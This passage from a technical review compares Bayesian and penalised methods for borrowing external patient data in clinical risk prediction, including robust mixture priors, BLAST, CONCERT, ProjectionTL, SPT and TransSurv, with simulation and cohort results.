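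Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Extrapolation of Treatment Effects* that estimating ν from two source studies requires a very strong prior on it. The method also assumes that nothing known in advance distinguishes the target from the other cohorts. A children's hospital borrowing data from adult hospitals would violate that assumption.

These priors are more alike than they look. For normally distributed data and a single source, Wang and colleagues show that a hierarchical prior with a fixed ν matches a commensurate prior with 1/τ = 2ν², and also a power prior with

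a = 1 / (1 + 2ν²/σ²)

where σ is the standard error of the source estimate. By this formula, τ = 4 corresponds to a power of about 0.08 in the example. The name of the prior therefore matters less than how much it discounts the source and how it learns the discount.

### Adding a vague alternative

The robust mixture prior combines an informative component, built from the source data, with a vague one:

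prior = w × informative + (1 − w) × vague

The local data then update the weight:

new w = w × m₁ / [w × m₁ + (1 − w) × m₀]

Here m₁ and m₀ are the probabilities of the local data under the informative and vague components. When the local data are very unlikely under the informative component, which is called prior-data conflict, m₁ is small and most of the posterior weight moves to the vague component.

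In the table, the informative and vague components start with equal weights. The informative component uses the 500 external patients, and in the vague component all risks from 0% to 100% are equally likely.

| Events in 50 local patients | Local rate | New weight on the source | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 8 | 16% | 78% | 12% |
| 10 | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| 12 | 24% | 15% | 23% |
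| 15 | 30% | under 1% | 31% |

With 15 events the conflict is obvious, because the informative component gives only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of so many. With 10 events the local rate is twice the external rate, yet the weight on the source stays at 50%. The switch between components is also abrupt, so going from 10 to 12 events raises the local rate by 4 percentage points but the estimate by 7.

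The width of the vague component also affects the result. If the component spreads its probability over an implausibly wide range, it gives every result a low probability, and the source keeps most of the weight even when the data conflict with it. Fauvel and colleagues use a vague component that carries as much information as one patient in each arm of a trial.

### Why the right amount is hard to learn

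Suppose a method gives the local estimate a fixed share v of the weight and the external estimate the rest. If s is the local standard error and d is the gap between the true local value and the external estimate, the average squared error is v²s² + (1 − v)²d². Using local data alone gives s². Borrowing therefore helps only if

d < s × √[(1 + v) / (1 − v)]

Borrowing starts to do harm when the true gap between the source and local values exceeds 1.7 standard errors of the local estimate if the two estimates have equal weight, or close to 1 if the source has nearly all the weight. But a true gap of 1.5 standard errors would be statistically significant only about a third of the time, even if the source value were known exactly. A small local cohort is therefore usually too small to detect a gap at which borrowing starts to do harm.

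With the normalised power prior, local data can contradict a single external source quite clearly but can barely confirm it. If every power from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, the average power is 0.5. After 15 events in 50 local patients, the average falls to about 0.11, and the estimated risk is about 24%. Five events in 50 would match the external rate exactly, but would raise the average only from 0.5 to 0.53. Even with an unlimited number of local patients, a perfect match would raise it only to 0.6.

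Adaptive methods also use the same local data to estimate the risk and to decide how much to borrow. Wang and colleagues warn that this makes the methods sensitive to unusual local samples. For example, a hospital with a true risk of 20% will sometimes have only five events in its first 50 patients. The robust mixture would then put 90% of the weight on an external prior that is wrong.

### What simulated trials found

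Fauvel and colleagues compared 14 methods on simulated trials modelled on six real drugs. In most cases, adult trials supplied the source estimate and the target was a smaller trial in children. The methods estimated the treatment effect, which is the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients. Fauvel and colleagues tried 56 combinations of method and settings, with the true effect in the target equal to the source estimate, half of it, or zero.

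The first three columns of results show the median squared error relative to analysing the target alone, so values below 1 mean that borrowing reduced this error. The last column shows how often 95% intervals contained the truth when the true effect was zero.

| Method | Same effect | Half the effect | No effect | Interval coverage, no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commensurate prior | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 94% |
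| Robust mixture | 0.27 | 0.76 | 1.35 | 88% |
| Normalised power prior | 0.23 | 0.61 | 1.58 | 78% |
| Fixed power prior | 0.20 | 0.66 | 1.78 | 55% |
| Pool unless a test finds a difference | 0.59 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 78% |
| Always pool | 0.08 | 0.72 | 2.66 | 4% |

The commensurate prior was the safest but gained the least when the populations agreed. It was safer partly because it borrowed less. In one set of simulations with 117 patients per arm and matching effects, it borrowed the equivalent of about 23 patients per arm, compared with 134 for the robust mixture. Among settings that borrowed similar amounts, the commensurate prior's error was typically 17% above the lowest, while the fixed power prior's was within 7%. The commensurate prior's safety also depended on the prior for τ. When that prior was very vague, the error could reach 2.5 times the error from using the target data alone.

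For most methods, borrowing reduced the error only when the gap between populations was below about 1 to 1.6 target standard errors, close to the limit given by the formula for fixed weights. For the commensurate prior, the limit was typically 2.2. Using a test for a difference to decide whether to pool did badly on nearly every measure. Such a test often misses gaps large enough to do harm, and the method then uses the source data at full weight.

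Borrowing did much less for hypothesis tests. In 94% of the comparisons, tests with borrowing differed in power by less than 1 percentage point from an ordinary test on the target data with the same false positive rate. This limitation matters more to regulators than to someone building a risk model, who needs accurate estimates.

Each simulation used one fixed source estimate and a limited set of tuning values, so the ranking may not carry over to other problems. Wang and colleagues also found no method that was best overall in their review of 218 methods (184 of them Bayesian) from 159 papers. They note that most papers propose a new method and compare it with only a few others. There is no agreed way to measure whether two populations are similar enough, or to decide how much borrowing is acceptable. The review excluded methods designed for prediction.

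### From treatment effects to predictions

A prediction model has to estimate the risk itself, and risks tend to vary between hospitals more than treatment effects do. A treatment effect compares two groups at the same hospital, so anything that raises both groups' risks equally cancels out of the difference. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that borrowing treatment effects may be safer than borrowing absolute outcomes.

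Adjusting for covariates can remove some apparent conflict between the external and local data. With a prior on the overall risk, the gap between Populations A and B would be large, but a model that includes severity can borrow fully because the two populations differ only in their mix of cases. Developers can also select the external patients who most resemble the local ones before borrowing, as Chen and colleagues recommend. In their HIV example, matching on covariates reduced the external data from 822 patients to 103. A prior that discounts the external data is still useful after matching because matching cannot correct for unrecorded factors or changes in care.

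A model with many covariates has many unknown coefficients, and the developer has to decide which of them to share. In a melanoma example, Chen and colleagues used hierarchical and commensurate priors that shared covariate effects between two trials but not the baseline risk. These priors added almost no information about two-year relapse-free survival, which depends mostly on the baseline risk.

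Some methods discount individual patients instead. The latent exchangeability prior treats the source as a mixture of patients who follow the target's model and patients who do not, and it estimates who belongs to which group. Chen and colleagues cite a simulation in which the benefit disappeared as the source gained patients unlike the target's, while the number of similar patients stayed the same.

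Borrowing also has to be judged differently when the goal is prediction. *A Principled Approach to Bayesian Transfer Learning* (Bretherton, Bon and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving out one target patient at a time, fitting the model to the source data and the remaining target patients, and scoring the prediction for the patient left out. Scoring patients who were also used for fitting favours the target data too strongly. In the paper's simulations, scoring that way could make ignoring the source data look better even when both populations had identical parameters.

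Leave-one-out scores avoid this bias but are still noisy in small cohorts. With 10 events in 50 local patients and the same external data as before, the total log score (the sum of the log probabilities given to the actual outcomes) is −26.08 for a power of 0 and −26.13 for a power of 0.1. This difference is far too small to guide the choice, even though the estimated risk is 20% with the first power and 15% with the second.

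### Borrowing whole sources or single coefficients

An intercept update works well in Population C because severity has almost the same coefficient there as in A (2.23 and 2.20 on the log-odds scale), and mainly the intercept differs. A single power for the whole dataset discounts the coefficient and the intercept together, so it cannot be used to borrow the coefficient while estimating the intercept from local data alone.

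In genetic data, there may be thousands of coefficients and several possible sources. BLAST, which Jamshidian and Telesca (2025) introduce in *Bayesian Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Adaptive Shrinkage*, decides which sources to use. It assumes that the target's coefficients equal a set shared by the useful sources plus a correction:

β = w + δ

Both w and δ have horseshoe priors, which pull most values almost to zero but leave a few large ones nearly unchanged. The target can therefore differ from the sources in a few coefficients without losing the benefit of the rest. The algorithm repeats these steps thousands of times:

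1. Label each source as useful or not. The labels are arbitrary at first.
2. Draw plausible values of w and δ from the useful sources and the target, and fit separate coefficients to the other sources.
3. For each source in turn, compare how probable all the data are with it in the useful group and outside it, then redraw its label using these probabilities.

The final estimate averages over the draws, so a source labelled useful in 70% of them contributes to 70% of them.

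Jamshidian and Telesca tested BLAST on simulated data with 200 covariates, only six of which affected the outcome. The target and each of the ten sources had 150 cases. When at least six sources were useful, BLAST did about as well as a version given a list of the useful sources, or slightly better. When four or fewer were useful, that version did better, so BLAST is least effective at choosing sources when most of them are misleading.

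Its labels also depend on a tuning choice. With many covariates, the comparison in step 3 can be so lopsided that the labels stop changing. In these simulations, the algorithm multiplied the log probabilities by 0.005 so that it could explore more combinations. As a result, the share of draws that include a source is no longer strictly the probability that the source is useful.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object to judging a source as a whole in *Covariate-Elaborated Robust Partial Information Transfer with Conditional Spike-and-Slab Prior*. A source that is right about 190 coefficients and badly wrong about ten may be rejected entirely, or accepted with its errors. Their method, CONCERT, makes a separate decision for every covariate in every source. For covariate j in source k, the prior is

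βⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ = βⱼ with probability 1 − qₖ

βⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ ~ N(βⱼ, τₖ²) with probability qₖ

where βⱼ is the target's coefficient and τₖ is a large standard deviation, not a precision as in the commensurate prior. In the first case, the source's data help to estimate βⱼ. In the second, the source's coefficient may be far from the target's, so it has little influence. A similar prior on βⱼ itself decides whether the covariate matters at all. For linear regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that the more sources share a coefficient, the weaker the effect that the method can detect in the target.

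With ten sources and 200 covariates, there are 2,200 yes/no decisions and 2²²⁰⁰ possible combinations. CONCERT replaces the exact posterior with an approximation that needs only 2,200 separate probabilities. Small target cohorts remain a problem even with these finer decisions. A difference of 1.5 local standard errors between a target coefficient and the source's is as hard to detect as it was for the single risk in the earlier example.

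*Hierarchical Projection for Adaptive Knowledge Transfer* by Pal and Gu (2026) combines both levels. They argue that CONCERT does not learn how strongly each source should contribute once a coefficient counts as shared. Their method, ProjectionTL, needs only the fitted coefficients from each source, not patient records:

1. Estimate the target's coefficients from local data alone.
2. Measure how closely each source's coefficients point in the same direction, using cosine similarity, which ignores their overall size.
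3. Use these similarities to set a prior on the source weights, with an extra "no-borrow" option that pulls the coefficients towards zero. The weighted average of the sources becomes the centre of the prior for the target.
4. Draw coefficients from the posterior and simplify each draw with a lasso-type penalty, which is lighter for coefficients on which the sources agree with the local estimate.

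The method depends on the estimate in step 1, which is noisy in the small cohorts where borrowing is needed. The paper describes this estimate in one place as using all the target data and in another as using a held-out part. If it uses all the data, the same patients' data helps set the prior and then updates it, which can make the results look more certain than they are.

Two details weaken the protection against bad sources. ProjectionTL reverses the sign of any source that points away from the target, so a source with every effect reversed counts as perfectly aligned. The penalty in step 4 also responds only weakly to disagreement when coefficients are small. Each source adds exp(−difference²) to a coefficient's agreement score. If the local estimate is 0.5, the size of the real effects in the BLAST simulations, a source estimate of zero still adds 0.78, compared with 1 for an exact match.

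## How well borrowing predicts, and how much local data it needs

Borrowing does not require a full Bayesian analysis. A developer can instead fit a model to local patients with a penalty that pulls its coefficients towards those of a source model, by minimising

Σ(yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + α Σ(βⱼ − bⱼ)²

The first sum is the squared error on local patients, b contains the source model's coefficients, and α sets how strongly the new coefficients are pulled toward them. If the model predicts only an average, the solution is (n × local average + α × source average) / (n + α), so the source average has the same weight as α extra local patients.

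For normally distributed outcomes, penalising squared differences from the source model's coefficients gives the most probable coefficients under a normal prior centred on the source model. A penalised method produces only that one estimate, while a Bayesian method produces a whole posterior. Penalised methods also tend to set the amount of borrowing by cross-validation, whereas Bayesian methods tend to use a prior. Good results for one method are therefore weak evidence for the other.

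### Three regimes in intensive care

Londschien and colleagues used this penalty to refit their linear anchor regression models to new intensive-care databases. For boosted trees, they kept each tree's splits and moved each leaf's value part of the way towards the value that best fitted the local patients. Leaves that no local patient reached kept their old values.

They drew random samples of 25, 35, 50, 70, 100 and more patients from the target database, with 20 samples of each size. They then compared three models on other patients from the same database: the source model unchanged, the source model refitted to the sample, and a new model trained on the sample alone. They chose the amount of borrowing by cross-validation within the sample.

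The best model depended on the number of local patients. With very few, the unchanged source model did best, probably because a tiny sample is too noisy even for choosing how much to borrow. With more patients, refitting the source model did best. With a large local sample, the model trained on local patients alone did best.

For five of the six core databases, a model trained only on local data needed roughly 1,500 to 15,000 patients to match the unchanged source model, depending on the database and the outcome. The source data stopped helping once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. The exception was the Salzburg database, which differed from the others about as much as the Chicago hospitals did.

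In the Chinese children's hospital, the source data were only about as useful as data from 100 local patients for predicting lactate or creatinine. The core databases supply roughly 160,000 training patients with creatinine data, so for predicting creatinine, one local child was as useful as well over a thousand patients from elsewhere.

These figures are rough because Londschien and colleagues extrapolated the performance curves beyond the number of patients they had, and only two of the core databases contain more than 50,000 patients. The point at which source data stop helping also depends on the method. The refitted trees keep the source model's splits, so a more flexible way of borrowing might help for longer.

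Each patient also contributes many data points, because the models make a new prediction every hour. The Amsterdam database has about 42 kidney-injury predictions per patient, so a hospital with one record per patient could not expect the same thresholds to apply. For the two yes/no outcomes, the study measured how well the models picked out patients who went on to have the event, but not whether the predicted probabilities were accurate.

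### Why a source is worth a limited number of patients

A simple calculation shows why the numbers vary so much. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate one risk, p, and knows the risk elsewhere exactly, but the two differ by d. An estimate from n local patients has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n, and the external figure has a squared error of d². The two are equal when

n = p(1 − p) / d²

If the local risk is 20%, an external figure that is wrong by 10 percentage points is as accurate as an estimate from 16 local patients. An error of 5 points corresponds to 64 patients, and an error of 1 point to 1,600.

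With the best possible weights, combining the two estimates is like adding that number of patients to the local sample. A source worth 64 patients doubles the effective sample of a hospital that has 64 of its own, but adds less than 1% to a sample of 10,000. In practice the gain is smaller, and can be negative, because the hospital does not know d.

A larger source would not help in this calculation, but it can help with real prediction models, because more data make the source model more accurate and may cover more kinds of patient. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, by Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2025), tests this on a large scale with ICareFM, a network pretrained on 650,000 intensive-care stays from the United States, Europe and China. The network was trained to predict the timing of events in patients' records, without labels for any particular task. It outperformed conventional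 models in a range of tests, including some at hospitals absent from its training data.

According to Londschien and colleagues, quadrupling the external data improved ICareFM's performance in new hospitals about as much as doubling the local data would. They also report that its external data were as useful as data from several thousand local patients. If the pattern continued, raising that equivalent from 5,000 to 10,000 local patients would take about 2.6 million stays. The two studies share several authors and much of their data, so their similar estimates do not independently confirm each other.

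*Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) also pretrained a network on pooled hospital records and adapted it to a database left out of pretraining. The adapted network predicted deaths better than models trained only on that database, particularly when fewer than 5,000 cases were available. This result is consistent with the intensive-care thresholds, although the model is at an early stage.

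### Borrowing the shape of a risk curve separately from its level

A source model may predict too many deaths across a new hospital's patients and still correctly describe how risk rises with tumour size. A single weight for the whole source model, like the one in the power prior, would discount the accurate tumour-size effect along with the inaccurate overall death rate.

Cao and Tian (2026), in *Source projection for calibrated transfer learning in survival prediction*, therefore borrow the two separately. Their penalised method, Source Projection Transfer (SPT), fits a generalised additive model, which adds up a smooth curve for each numerical covariate and a fixed effect for each category:

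1. Apply the source model to the local patients and convert its predictions to log-odds. Any model that predicts risks will do, and the hospital needs no source records.
2. Approximate these log-odds using the same curves and effects as the local model. If the local model has no interactions between covariates, the approximation has none either.
3. Separately, update the intercept of the source predictions to match the local outcome rate.
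4. Fit the local model to local outcomes while pulling it in two ways. One penalty pulls its curves towards a fraction ρ of the source curves, and another, with weight τ, pulls its predicted risks towards the updated source predictions.

The local data determine ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, and cross-validation chooses τ from four values between 0 and 1.

Cao and Tian measured the benefit of this separation in simulations with 3,000 source patients and 500 local ones. When the source risks were too high but the curves were right, SPT improved the Brier score by 3.1% over a purely local model. Borrowing only the updated predictions improved it by 1.1%, and borrowing only the curves by 2.1%.

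Pooling also caused clear negative transfer in the simulations. When two covariates had different effects in the two populations, the local model had a Brier score of 0.174 and a model trained on the pooled records scored 0.180. Giving each cohort its own intercept did not help, because the cohorts differed in their covariate effects. SPT scored 0.172, but in a similar simulation with 1,000 local patients, the local model was slightly better than SPT.

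A bad source can also make SPT's predictions slightly worse. When every effect in the source was reversed, SPT rejected the source curves in all 600 fits, but in 209 of them it still gave some weight to the source predictions. Its Brier score was on average 0.3% worse than the local model's, compared with 7% worse for a version that always used the full source curves.

### From Swedish patients to METABRIC

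Cao and Tian used 2,648 patients from SCAN-B, a Swedish breast cancer cohort, to help predict deaths among 1,815 patients in METABRIC, another breast cancer cohort. The models used seven routine covariates to predict death within three, four and five years. Cao and Tian held out a third of the METABRIC patients at a time for testing and drew training samples of different sizes from the rest.

With 250 local patients, SPT had the lowest average Brier score of the nine methods at all three horizons. The table shows five of the methods at four years. The last two columns give the difference in four-year mortality, in percentage points, between patients who had cancer in their lymph nodes and patients who had none.

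| Model | Brier score | AUC | Extra deaths, 1–3 affected nodes | Extra deaths, 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPT | 0.128 | 0.75 | 5.3 | 22.5 |
| Local patients only | 0.131 | 0.73 | 9.5 | 28.0 |
| SCAN-B model, unchanged | 0.141 | 0.70 | – | – |
| Pooled records | 0.133 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 12.7 |
| Pooled, with separate intercepts | 0.130 | 0.74 | 0.2 | 16.4 |
| Actual outcomes | – | – | 9.7 | 27.8 |

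Pooling ranked patients better than local data alone but gave a worse Brier score, so it was harmful for anyone who needed accurate risks. Lymph node status helps explain this. In SCAN-B, patients with one to three affected nodes died no more often within four years than patients with none. Because SCAN-B, the Swedish cohort, was much larger, it dominated the pooled model, which therefore predicted almost no extra risk for such patients in METABRIC, an error that a separate intercept could not correct.

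SPT reduced this distortion but did not remove it. It predicted only about half of the true difference for one to three nodes, while the local model was nearly right on average. The local estimates varied more from sample to sample, so neither method was consistently more accurate for these group differences. A hospital that chose SPT for its better overall score would still need to check its predictions for important subgroups.

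Four years was also the prediction horizon most favourable to SPT. At three and five years, its advantage over the two pooled models was small enough to be due to chance.

The benefit of borrowing shrank as the local sample grew. With 100 METABRIC patients, SPT's AUC was 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points higher than the local model's, depending on the horizon. With 250, the gain was 1.7 to 2.9 points. With all roughly 1,210 training patients, the gain was 0.7 points at three years, and neither AUC nor Brier score differed clearly at any horizon.

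A refitted model can predict considerably better than a local model and still not beat the original model left unchanged. With 100 patients, SPT had an AUC of 0.70 for three-year mortality, compared with 0.65 for the local model, but the unchanged SCAN-B model reached 0.71 and also had a better Brier score. Half of these samples contained 11 or fewer deaths by three years, and SPT could not be fitted in 65 of the 300 samples, so Cao and Tian substituted a simpler local estimate. At four and five years, when more patients had died, SPT did better than the unchanged model.

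METABRIC therefore shows much the same progression as intensive care, but with far fewer patients. Results differ between horizons partly because the full training samples had about 140 deaths by three years and 265 by five, so a hospital deciding whether to refit should count its outcomes as well as its patients. Cao and Tian tested their own method, SPT, on only one pair of real cohorts, so these sample sizes may not apply elsewhere.

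### Choosing which cohorts to borrow from

Studies of gene activity often have dozens of possible source cohorts, and some of them can do harm. TransSurv, a penalised method from Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TransSurv*, screens the cohorts before borrowing. Like BLAST, it writes each source's gene effects as the target's effects plus a correction:

1. Fit a preliminary model to estimate the correction for each source cohort.
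2. Add up the absolute sizes of the corrections in each cohort, and rank the cohorts from the smallest total to the largest.
3. Keep the cohorts at the top of the ranking, adding more for as long as this improves performance within the local training data.
4. Fit the target and the remaining cohorts together, with lasso penalties on the shared gene effects and on the corrections.

TransSurv borrows only gene effects. Each cohort keeps its own baseline risk over time and its own effects for clinical covariates such as age.

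Qu and colleagues tested TransSurv on seven target cohorts. They randomly split each cohort 20 times, using 80% of patients for training and 20% for testing. The table shows the average C-index for TransSurv, a local lasso model, and two methods that borrow without screening.

| Target cohort | Local only | MetaSurv | ℓ₂,₁ transfer | TransSurv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastatic kidney cancer (trial) | 0.609 | 0.605 | 0.641 | 0.652 |
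| Kidney cancer | 0.688 | 0.638 | 0.697 | 0.736 |
| Breast cancer | 0.713 | 0.751 | 0.769 | 0.774 |
| Cervical cancer | 0.682 | 0.687 | 0.677 | 0.715 |
| Lung cancer | 0.590 | 0.509 | 0.600 | 0.615 |
| Ovarian cancer | 0.589 | 0.554 | 0.591 | 0.592 |
| Triple-negative breast cancer | 0.700 | 0.657 | 0.692 | 0.727 |

MetaSurv did worse than training on local data alone in five of the seven cohorts, and ℓ₂,₁ transfer did worse in two. For lung cancer, MetaSurv's ranking was barely better than guessing. Simple pooling, which the researchers tried in the first and last cohorts, made almost no difference. TransSurv did best in all seven, though its gain for ovarian cancer was negligible.

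In the kidney cancer trial, the possible sources were four cohorts of patients with stage I to stage IV disease. TransSurv rejected the stage I cohort in all 20 splits and kept the others. Rejecting stage I is plausible because every trial patient had metastatic cancer. But the methods differ in more than screening, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from leaving cohorts out.

TransSurv had a higher C-index than each alternative in at least 16 of the 20 splits for every target. The splits reuse the same patients, so this is much weaker evidence than 20 separate cohorts. Qu and colleagues were also testing their own method, and they did not vary the amount of local data or include calibration among their main measures.

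### Bayesian methods on Alzheimer's data

*Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (Huang, Lee and He, 2026) reports a similar problem in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a study that has recruited several cohorts over time. All the patients analyzed had mild cognitive impairment at the start. Within about two years, 38% of the 337 patients in the first cohort had developed dementia, compared with 17% of the 376 patients in the later ones.

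Before trying a Bayesian method, they fitted ordinary logistic regressions and tested them on held-out patients from the later cohorts, 16.8% of whom developed dementia:

| Training data | AUC | Average predicted risk | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later cohorts only | 0.918 | 18.3% | 0.084 |
| First cohort only | 0.923 | 24.8% | 0.088 |
| Both, pooled | 0.923 | 21.8% | 0.083 |

Pooling barely changed the AUC but made the average prediction 5 percentage points too high. The Brier score was no worse, so the harm was limited to this average error, which an intercept update would have removed. The cohorts' outcome rates differ by 21 percentage points, but the first cohort's model overpredicted by only 8, so differences in the patients' recorded covariates seem to account for much of the gap.

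One Bayesian method uses a neural network trained on simulated pairs of cohorts, some of which match and some of which differ in covariates, outcomes or both. Given summaries of two real cohorts, the network outputs an approximate posterior in about 8 milliseconds, while standard methods took seconds. In simulations with 100 local and 200 external patients where only the outcomes differed between cohorts, its bias was at most 0.15 for a true value of 1, compared with 0.66 to 0.96 for three other methods. When outcomes did not differ, the standard methods were often more precise.

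The ADNI result is less informative than it looks. The method estimated the log-odds of dementia in the later cohorts at −1.60, very close to the observed −1.58. But the prior made all values from −3 to 0 equally likely, which gives a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The posterior's standard deviation was 0.86, so the data had hardly changed the prior. The 95% interval corresponds to risks from 4% to 53%. It also extends beyond both limits of the prior, which an exact posterior could not do. Counting outcomes in the 376 later patients would give a standard error of only about 0.14.

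Pal and Gu also tested their Bayesian method, ProjectionTL, on ADNI data. They predicted scores on a short cognitive test from protein deposits in 166 brain regions, with source cohorts of 128 and 769 people. ProjectionTL had an average squared error of 3.95, compared with 4.12 to 4.60 for four other borrowing methods.

The method uses local patients twice, to set the prior and to update it, and the paper also checks the effect of this in a simulation. The gap between errors on new and training cases was 0.146 with double use and 0.240 when 30% of patients were reserved for setting the prior. The second version had only 105 patients left to estimate 200 coefficients, which alone might explain its worse result. The paper also has blanks where some results of the significance test should be.

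In Pal and Gu's simulations, ProjectionTL estimated the coefficients more accurately than models trained only on local data. ProjectionTL also outperformed four other borrowing methods on the ADNI patients, but that comparison didn't include a model trained only on local data, so it doesn't show whether borrowing improved the predictions.
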